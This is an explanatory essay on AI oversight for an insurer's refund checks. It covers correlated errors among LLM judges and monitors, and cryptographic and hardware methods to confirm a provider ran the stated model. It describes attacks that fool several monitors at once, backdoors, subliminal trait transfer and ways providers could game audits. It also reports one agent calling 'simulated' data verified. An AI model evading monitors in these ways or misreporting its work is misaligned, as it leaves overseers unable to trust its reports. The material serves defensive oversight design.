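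In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had revised after an earlier study exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

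Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in versions from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, and that compilers and testing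 may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the same is true of language models, the errors that remain after a developer's testing will tend to be ones that other developers missed too.

The experiment covered one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the results applied more widely. They concluded that N-version programming may still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

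### The chance that both checks miss

Two checks have independent errors if learning that one has missed a case does not change the chance that the other misses it. The chance that both miss a case is then p₁ × p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates.

When the errors are not independent, the chance that both miss differs from p₁p₂, and statisticians call the difference the covariance. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two errors, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation r, which is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that always miss the same cases. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

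P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the insurer has two models check each refund before paying it. Each misses 10% of malicious refunds, and either can block a payment (unlike the two stages of auto mode, which must both decide to block). If their errors are independent, 1% of malicious refunds get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% get past both (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09). The second model then catches only 54% of the malicious refunds that the first one misses, although it catches 90% of malicious refunds overall.

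Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the joint miss rate another way in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, as the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed. To measure both rates, the insurer could run both models on the same 1,000 known attacks and look at the hundred or so that the first model allows. If the second model also allows 46 of those, it catches only about 54% of the attacks that the first one missed, much less than its 90% catch rate suggests.

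Such tests can't establish that two models very rarely miss the same attack. If none of 3,000 attacks gets past both models, the true joint miss rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli make this argument about separately written programs. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming the programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to take it as given.

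Two models' errors can be correlated simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose neither model ever misses the easier half of the attacks, and each misses 20% of the harder half, independently of the other. Each then misses 10% of all attacks, but both miss the same 2%, double the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all attacks. The correlation between their errors is 0.11. The insurer loses the same money whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. If some refunds are hard to judge because the claim record lacks the necessary facts, buying a different model will not help much.

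The correlation can also understate the overlap. If one check misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 20%, at most 5% of attacks can get past both, and the correlation (r) cannot exceed about 0.46. A correlation of 0.4 would then mean that the weaker check misses about 90% of the attacks the stronger one misses.

All these rates are averages over a particular set of attacks, but a real attacker chooses which attacks to send. An attacker who finds wording that gets past both models can reuse it, so the real joint miss rate may be higher than the 4.6% measured on a test set. The insurer should also test with attacks designed to fool both models at once.

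Correlated errors have one small advantage when either model can block a payment. If each model wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate refunds, two independent models block 9.8% of them. At a correlation of 0.4, they block 7.9%, because more of their false alarms are on the same refunds.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results and a set of CV assessments. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

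Some of this agreement obviously comes from shared components. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one built on the other's text model, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of their shared errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

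The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they fail together, so it can't be used as the correlation r in the formula above. A checking model that answers only "allow" or "block" has only one possible wrong answer, so two such models always agree when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It gave less accurate models higher scores than they deserved, especially models from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If an insurer uses one model to check another's refunds and both misread the same clause about the windscreen excess, the checking model will approve the wrong refund because it would have proposed the same one.

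Some shared "errors" may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On a few of these, all or nearly all the models chose the same answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test. Wrong answer keys make models look more alike than they are, but they probably can't explain why models agree on wrong answers so widely.

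### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% if they are independent, so their results match on 82% by chance. The usual correction takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could remain:

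κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At a correlation of 0.4, the insurer's two checking models would give the same verdict on 89.2% of attacks. The formula then gives κ = (0.892 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.4, which matches the correlation because κ and r are equal for yes-or-no checks with equal miss rates.

Goel and colleagues improved this measure for multiple-choice questions in two ways and called the result CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer, so two models split 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike.

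The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, with no answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. Keeping a model from judging its own work therefore does not remove the bias, because a judge also favours other models that make similar mistakes.

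Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now about two years old. The researchers could not make a model less similar without also changing its ability, so they did not establish causation.

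An insurer can be safer with stronger checking models even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two weak models each miss 10% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, and two strong models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.4. Both weak models miss 2.8% of attacks, while both strong models miss 2.2%, even though their greater similarity reduces the benefit of adding the second one.

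### Nine judges and about two votes

With more than two checks, a single number can summarise how much independent information they provide. Suppose n judges vote, each vote has variance v, and every pair of votes has correlation r. The average of the votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent votes would have variance v/n, so the panel is as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

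effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The insurer's two models have a correlation of 0.4, so together they amount to 1.43 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 2.5, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, with r as the average correlation over all pairs of judges. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

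The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. A second method, which does not assume that all pairs are about equally correlated, gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two replies.

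| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs, main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better reply) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tests, the panel did worse than its best member. This comparison favors the single judge, because a user would need the right answers in advance to know which judge was best. Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would be among independent judges. In the main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas Kohli calculates about 0.02% for independent judges.

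Changing the prompt or the randomness setting made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that closed more of it on one test but did worse than a simple majority on another.

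A third of the sample was drawn from the items on which people disagreed most, so some items have no clear right answer. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Human panels had an estimated four to six on the same datasets, assuming annotators are interchangeable. None of the tests involved approving an agent's actions, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

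The number of effective votes also can't replace the joint miss rate. Raising the insurer's 10% miss rate to the power of 1.43 gives 3.7%, while the true joint rate at that correlation is 4.6%. Effective votes measure how much a user can learn from an average of opinions, but if any one model can block a payment, the insurer needs to count the attacks that get past all of them.

### Auditing judges for shared errors

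A designer could try to measure shared errors and give less weight to judges that duplicate others. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 18 models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their first measure captures joint failures that difficulty does not explain. For each pair of models, the researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how many of the other 16 models got it wrong. They then predicted how often the pair would fail together if difficulty were the only link, and counted the joint failures beyond that prediction. They gave easy questions more weight, because two good models that both fail an easy question probably share a blind spot. For the second measure, they took the questions that both models got wrong and tested whether the pair chose the same wrong option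 more often than that option's general popularity would predict.

Kuai and colleagues computed both measures on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 other questions, on law and business. Judges tended to approve more wrong answers when their own failures overlapped more with those of the model they were judging. The rank correlation (a measure of how closely two orderings match) was about 0.51 for both measures, whereas ordinary correlation between the two models' answers was almost no help in predicting how many wrong answers a judge would approve. On a set of mathematics problems, the rank correlations were about 0.45. But the first measure depends on how strongly it is set to favour easy questions, and only one of the six settings tried gave a statistically significant result on the mathematics problems.

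The researchers then used the measures to weight the judges' votes. Each judge's weight was proportional to

qᵏ × exp(−aR − bT)

where q is the judge's accuracy, R is its average overlap with the other judges, T is its overlap with the model under judgement, and k, a and b set how much each of these counts. The researchers chose the settings on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. A simple majority of the three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting by accuracy alone raised this to 88.1%, and adding the penalties for overlap raised it to 88.2%. Nearly all the benefit came from trusting better judges more, which needs no measure of dependence. Three judges may be too few for the correction to matter, but so far there is little reason for the insurer to build one.

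### Using a model from another provider

Buying the checking model from a different company is the easiest way to seek independence, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In Kohli's main test, pairs of judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full set of nine judges had.

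Results are slightly better when models review finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared review in a fresh context with review by a different model, using errors planted in code and documents over 900 review sessions. The fresh context did better on code, and the different model did better on documents. One review of each kind found 56.7% of the planted errors, more than two fresh-context reviews did. However, one model wrote all the material and only three models reviewed it, so it is hard to tell how much a reviewer's results depended on its skill and how much on its difference from the writer.

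Benchmarks also leave out a security benefit of using models from two companies. The trigger phrase for a backdoor in one company's model may do nothing to another's, unless both were trained on the same poisoned pages. If the insurer's two models come from one company, a single compromise there could affect both. This seems a good reason to use two companies even if their models' ordinary mistakes overlap, but none of these studies measured the benefit.

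### Giving the check different evidence

Two quite different models will both be wrong if they rely on the same false record. Suppose an attacker adds a false record of a second £150 charge to the insurer's claims database. Every model that checks the refund against that database will approve it, so adding more of these models would not help. A check against the payment processor's list of charges could catch the error.

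Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on questions or programming tasks. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake, such as a search result or another agent's message, had appeared before the final failure. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

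Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have reached 74% of the failures, meaning that it would have had the relevant information in view. They did not rerun the tasks with such a judge, so nobody knows how many failures it would have prevented. Instances of Claude did the reading and labelling, and no person checked a sample of the labels, though in 59% of the runs with an earlier human label for where the error began, Claude's label was within one step of it. The finding that agents often ignore evidence in front of them is more reliable than the 74% estimate.

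Luca Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), which Wang and colleagues summarise, provides more direct support from an experiment on payment approvals. Every attack that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. Zanolini compared rules that count how many monitors approve a payment with a rule that counts how many independent sources support it. At the same level of safety, the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while the source-counting rule blocked 0.9%.

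The insurer could adopt the second rule by requiring two records with separate origins before it pays, such as the claim record and the payment processor's list. Someone must confirm that the origins are separate. If a nightly job copies the processor's list from the claims database, both records come from the same source, and no model could detect this by reading them.

### Using a different kind of check

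A rule or a test works differently from a language model, so it may not make the same mistakes, though it will make others. Suppose 60% of malicious refund requests ask for more than the customer paid, and the other 40% ask for a plausible amount but lie about the reason. A rule that caps refunds at the amount paid catches all of the first group and none of the second.

If a checking model that misses 10% of attacks is used alongside such a rule, the share that gets past both depends on which attacks the model misses. If they are all inflated requests, the rule catches every one and no attack gets through. If they are all requests for plausible amounts with false pretexts, the rule catches none of them and the full 10% gets through. The insurer should therefore choose and tune its checking model on plausible amounts with false pretexts, because the rule already catches inflated requests.

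Wang and colleagues argue that an automated test is better than a model's judgement on the requirements the test covers. But they estimated that tests could have reached only 21% of the failures they studied, compared with 74% for an independent judge. Running the same model again can expose a faulty or dishonest inference engine, but it will repeat the model's own mistakes.

The strictest kind of check is a formal proof that a program meets its specification. If a language model writes the proof, a small program can verify each step, so the model's errors in the proof do little harm. But the model may also have written the specification, and a correct proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. A developer could have a model write the specification twice and compare the results, but both versions may contain the same misunderstanding.

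*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested whether writing the two versions in different formal languages helps. Among pairs in which both versions were wrong, the share that were wrong in the same way fell from 25.2% with one language to 21.9% with two on one set of programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Using two languages therefore reduced shared mistakes somewhat but did not eliminate them. Knight and Leveson had noticed the same weakness in an earlier experiment, in which one person wrote all the specifications, in three languages. They called that kind of independence "syntactic only".

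Knight and Leveson also pointed out that hardware engineers analyse how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance. The insurer could do the same by listing what its checks share, such as a base model, a database or a policy document, and asking what would happen if any one of them were wrong.

### When one model trains on another's output

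Two models can share a source of error that no such list would show unless somebody recorded how they were trained. Developers often train models on text written by other models because it is cheap and plentiful. The insurer might do the same, using thousands of its working model's past decisions to train a small, fast checking model. If the working model has been wrongly approving a certain kind of claim, the checker will learn to approve it too.

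Removing the bad decisions from the training data may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the resulting data, which contained only numbers. The student sometimes took on the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and writing replies such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model, and another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

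The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base, meaning they started from the same trained weights. The insurer's models probably share a base too, since a company that fine-tunes a checker often starts from the model it already uses. A student built on a different base would be safer, though it could still pick up mistakes that are visible in the data.

Researchers disagree about how far the result extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. According to the paper, OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is hard to test on the GPT models. LoRA is popular because it needs little computing power, so even an effect limited to LoRA could occur in many checking models. The experiments also do not establish that a blind spot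 for a certain kind of fraud, which is very different from a fondness for cats, would pass through unrelated data in the same way.

Reading the training data cannot prove that a checker is independent of the model it checks. The insurer can ask the supplier which base model the checker started from and which models' output was used to train it. It should also test the finished checker on the working model's known mistakes, because a blind spot that the two models share will appear there, whatever its cause.

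## Checking that the engine ran the right model

The insurer can test a checking model for blind spots before using it, but the results hold only if the inference engine later runs that same model. Many companies rent their models from a provider, which runs the engine on its own servers and returns only text. The insurer can't tell whether a reply came from the stated model, weights and input by judging whether the reply is acceptable, because a cheaper model may happen to propose the correct £150 refund and the stated model may propose an incorrect one.

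A provider can save money by serving a smaller model under a larger one's name. It can also quantize the weights (store each number in fewer bits), which makes the model faster but may make its answers worse. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider could insert its own instructions before the customer's to promote a product. An intruder on the server could load weights that contain a backdoor, or leave the model unchanged and edit its output, for example from "£150" to "£1,500". If somebody swaps the checking model, the miss rate measured on the original no longer applies to the model that approves refunds.

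Honest mistakes can do similar damage. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference version's. The paper also cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the engine from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

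### Signing the weight file

A model's publisher can compute a hash of the weight file and sign the hash with a private key. The hash is a short string that changes if any bit of the file changes. Before loading the weights, the engine recomputes the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check it against the signature. An attacker who alters the file in the model store can then get it loaded only if he also has the private key or controls the engine.

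A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the signer made it. This matters because many users run quantized files that a third party made from the developer's original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 such releases, and none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion. The researchers repeated the conversion for four of them using the information the publisher had disclosed, and none of the resulting 4-bit files matched the published ones. An outsider who rebuilds a file and gets a different result therefore can't tell whether the cause is rounding or tampering. One compiler setting made the conversion repeatable on all the machines tested, with almost no loss of quality, but the conversion software does not use it by default.

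Signing also relies on the engine to check the signature. If the provider controls the engine, the insurer needs other evidence of which model ran.

### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

The insurer could rerun some of the provider's replies on a machine it trusts and compare the results. However, an engine running the right model often gives different answers to the same request. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If an engine kept only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1,010. Real engines keep more digits but still round, and the order of their additions depends on the GPU type, the software version and the number of requests they are handling together.

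When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the engine picks, and everything after that token may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs from the same input over 1,000 runs, even though the engine always chose the highest-scoring token. Engines usually also add randomness deliberately by drawing each token from among the likely ones.

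A verifier can keep small differences from compounding by feeding the provider's whole reply into the model instead of generating a new one. The model then processes every token in a single pass, which is also much faster than generating the reply one token at a time.

### TOPLOC and DiFR

TOPLOC compares numbers from inside the model. Before choosing a token, a model produces a list of numbers called its final hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama 3.1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider's engine takes the 128 largest entries and their positions and encodes them as a polynomial that fits into 258 bytes. TOPLOC uses the largest entries because rounding affects small ones more.

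The verifier runs the reply through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 entries. A computer stores each entry as an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Hidden changes to the instructions produced at least 67, and swapping the model produced at least 125. The check therefore flagged no honest runs and missed none of these changes. It had more trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect. Creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

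TOPLOC also has a weakness that matters to the insurer. Its fingerprint shows that the stated model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the reply, then run the large model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. An intruder who inserted "£1,500" into the reply could get one the same way, by running the large model over the altered text.

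DiFR's main method, Token-DiFR, closes this hole by checking how the engine chose each token. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, a number from which both can generate the same sequence of random values. For each possible token i, the engine computes

score(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i)

where ℓ(i) is the model's own rating of the token, g(i) is a random value from the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness counts. The engine picks the token with the highest score. The verifier computes the same scores and measures how far the provider's token falls below its own top choice. The gap is zero if they chose the same token, as they did more than 98% of the time in honest runs. Rounding can swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, which leaves a small gap, while a token that somebody inserted will usually leave a large one.

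Karvonen and colleagues averaged these gaps and could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler shortcut, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They also tried to fool a simpler test, which measures the text's average likelihood under the reference model. When they adjusted the temperature to make that average look right, as a cheating provider could, the simpler test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the cheating.

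It works best when the verifier uses the same hardware and software as the provider. With mixed hardware, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one Qwen model. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the model's internal numbers as TOPLOC does and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. It sends a quarter to three-quarters less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy but, like TOPLOC, does not check how the engine chose the tokens.

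The insurer should set an alarm for any single large gap, in addition to checking the average gap. If an intruder changes one amount in a 200-token reply, the average may barely move, although the gap at that token is very large. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores emphasising rare, large gaps were better at detecting a bug that affected 1% of tokens.

TOPLOC and DiFR both require the verifier to have the model's weights, so the insurer can use these methods on an open model but not on one whose developer keeps the weights secret. Token-DiFR also needs the seed. A customer without the seed can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for those requests. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved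 differently during emissions tests.

### Making reruns exact

Tolerances give a dishonest provider some room to cheat, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that verifiers often don't need them. On NVIDIA GPUs, most of the apparent randomness came from unrecorded conditions. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of GPU, weights, software, division of work among GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Most of these rarely change, so the only extra number the provider has to log at each step is the batch size. A few routines still gave varying results because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but the provider can avoid them by choosing different software.

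Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates, on an ordinary processor, how four types of GPU round numbers. In the attention part of a small Qwen model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check a provider without buying the same GPUs, though the program covers only one model design so far.

An engine can instead add numbers in the same order however busy it is. Two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that this gives up much of the parallel work that makes GPUs fast, and proposes generating tokens normally, checking them with a fixed order of additions and redoing any that differ. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one early version of the fixed-order approach, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

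### How many responses to rerun

Suppose the insurer reruns a random 1% of responses and the engine cheats on a fraction f of them. Assume for now that a rerun always exposes cheating. For any one response, the chance that the engine cheated and that the insurer reran it is 0.01 × f. The chance that n responses pass without a detection is (1 − 0.01f)ⁿ, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 0.01f)ⁿ

If the engine runs the wrong model for a tenth of responses, the insurer has a 63% chance of catching it within 1,000 responses and a 95% chance within about 3,000.

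| Share of responses with cheating | Responses until a 95% chance of detection | Dishonest responses by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 299 |
| 10% | 2,995 | about 300 |
| 1% | 29,956 | about 300 |

If the engine returns dishonest responses less often, the insurer takes longer to catch one, but the first one it catches is still, on average, the hundredth. Random checks strongly deter a provider that wants to save money on millions of requests, but they do little to deter an intruder who needs to change only one refund and has a 99% chance of going undetected. The insurer should therefore rerun the request behind every large refund before paying it and use random checks for the rest.

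If a rerun exposes cheating only with probability d, the 0.01f in the formula becomes 0.01fd. A short reply may not contain the 300 tokens needed for Token-DiFR to detect 4-bit weights, so d could be well below 1 unless the insurer pools several replies. If each rerun has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest response, the 30 reruns in 3,000 responses have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A first alarm should therefore lead to more reruns rather than an accusation.

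The provider must also commit to its responses before it learns which ones the insurer will check. Checking can then take little compute even for a very large service, because the chance of detection depends on the number of reruns and not on the total traffic. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 reruns give a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its work. For a large model, about three server processors could do the arithmetic for these reruns in a day, or at least thirty if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding.

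### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the insurer needs neither the weights nor a rerun. Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement to be proved as C(x, w) = y, where C is the model's calculation, x is the input, y is the output and w is the set of weights, which can stay secret. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that ties it to those exact weights.
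2. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and records the intermediate results.
3. It expresses the whole calculation as equations between polynomials.
4. The verifier tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false equation almost always fails. In practice, a hash usually supplies the random points, and the provider can produce the proof on its own.

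A proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

Proving has become much faster. In 2024, zkLLM needed nearly fifteen minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which is too slow for conversation. But a refund can wait two minutes, and 6 cents is a small cost for checking a £150 payment.

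The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, which does not always behave like the original. In Solberg's tests, the two versions ranked the same next token first only 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics. The insurer would need to measure miss rates again on the whole-number version.

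Sable is also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove runs of a 400-billion-parameter Llama model at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, but by default each proof checks only one output token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a project independent of FlashProve, aims to prove replies from secret models without changing how the provider serves them. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

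Another way to save time is to prove only part of each run. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 pieces, had the provider commit to the values passing between them, and then proved the first piece, the last piece and three others chosen at random. Making the proof took 21 minutes, but running the model in whole-number arithmetic took more than 13 hours, for a context of at most eight tokens. If one of the 161 middle pieces is false, a single audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding it, and raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits.

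Lim and Yong, whose company plans to use the method, also tested an attack on the audit's random choice of pieces. If the provider can predict which pieces will be chosen, it can keep making small changes to its false values until the audit misses them. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The random choice therefore has to come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed to its values.

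Even a complete proof refers to the committed weights, not a model's name. If the weights are secret, the insurer needs someone it trusts to confirm that they belong to the model it tested. Lim and Yong point to an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to specially built weights that satisfy the model's equations but need very little computation.

### Trusting the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's own administrators cannot read or change through software. It can run an ordinary inference engine at something close to normal speed. The evidence comes from attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about exactly which software is running on it. The insurer would use it like this:

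1. The insurer sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old statement.
2. The processor, which hashed each piece of software as it loaded, signs the hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU makes a similar statement about itself.
3. The insurer checks the manufacturer's certificate for each key and compares the hashes with those of the engine it expects.
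4. If everything matches, the insurer sends the customer's email over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes a similar check before a user's device sends a request. The attestation covers the weights only if the engine hashes them too, or refuses to load a file without the right signature. Attestation makes up for the main weakness of signing by giving the insurer evidence that the engine checks the signature.

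The insurer no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, but it must still trust the companies that made the processor and the GPU, including their firmware and their handling of keys. It must also trust whoever wrote the engine. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that the program built from it has that hash.

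Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. A large model writing a long reply does a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved, so it loses little speed. A small checking model that handles many short requests can lose a larger share of its speed.

The protection has known weaknesses. Another program on the same machine may be able to infer secrets from timing or memory-use patterns. Someone with physical access, which the provider usually has, may tamper with the connections to the memory. A stolen signing key would let an attacker forge statements. The hashes describe the software as it loaded, so they won't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the engine. A cryptographic proof avoids these hardware risks, and anyone can check it years later.

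Trusted hardware can also allow reruns when the weights are secret. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor selects some of a provider's requests, and a full-precision copy of the model runs them again inside a protected environment. The auditor then checks how far the original results differ from the new ones. The researchers tested this against providers that substitute a smaller model or use 8-bit arithmetic.

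### When the right model does the wrong thing

None of these methods would have stopped the email with hidden instructions, because the right model, with the right weights, read exactly what the customer sent and proposed a £1,500 refund. A rerun would produce the same output, a proof would pass and the attestation would be genuine.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents on shared supercomputers, where an agent may read a data file an attacker has planted. The paper uses "attestation" in a different sense, for signed reports about what an agent does. In its system, AEGIS, a monitor on each computer records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and the network connections it makes. Every second the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the agent's actions with a list of what its job allows and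 can slow, suspend or end the job. The verifier also looks for agents that pass data to one another through shared files.

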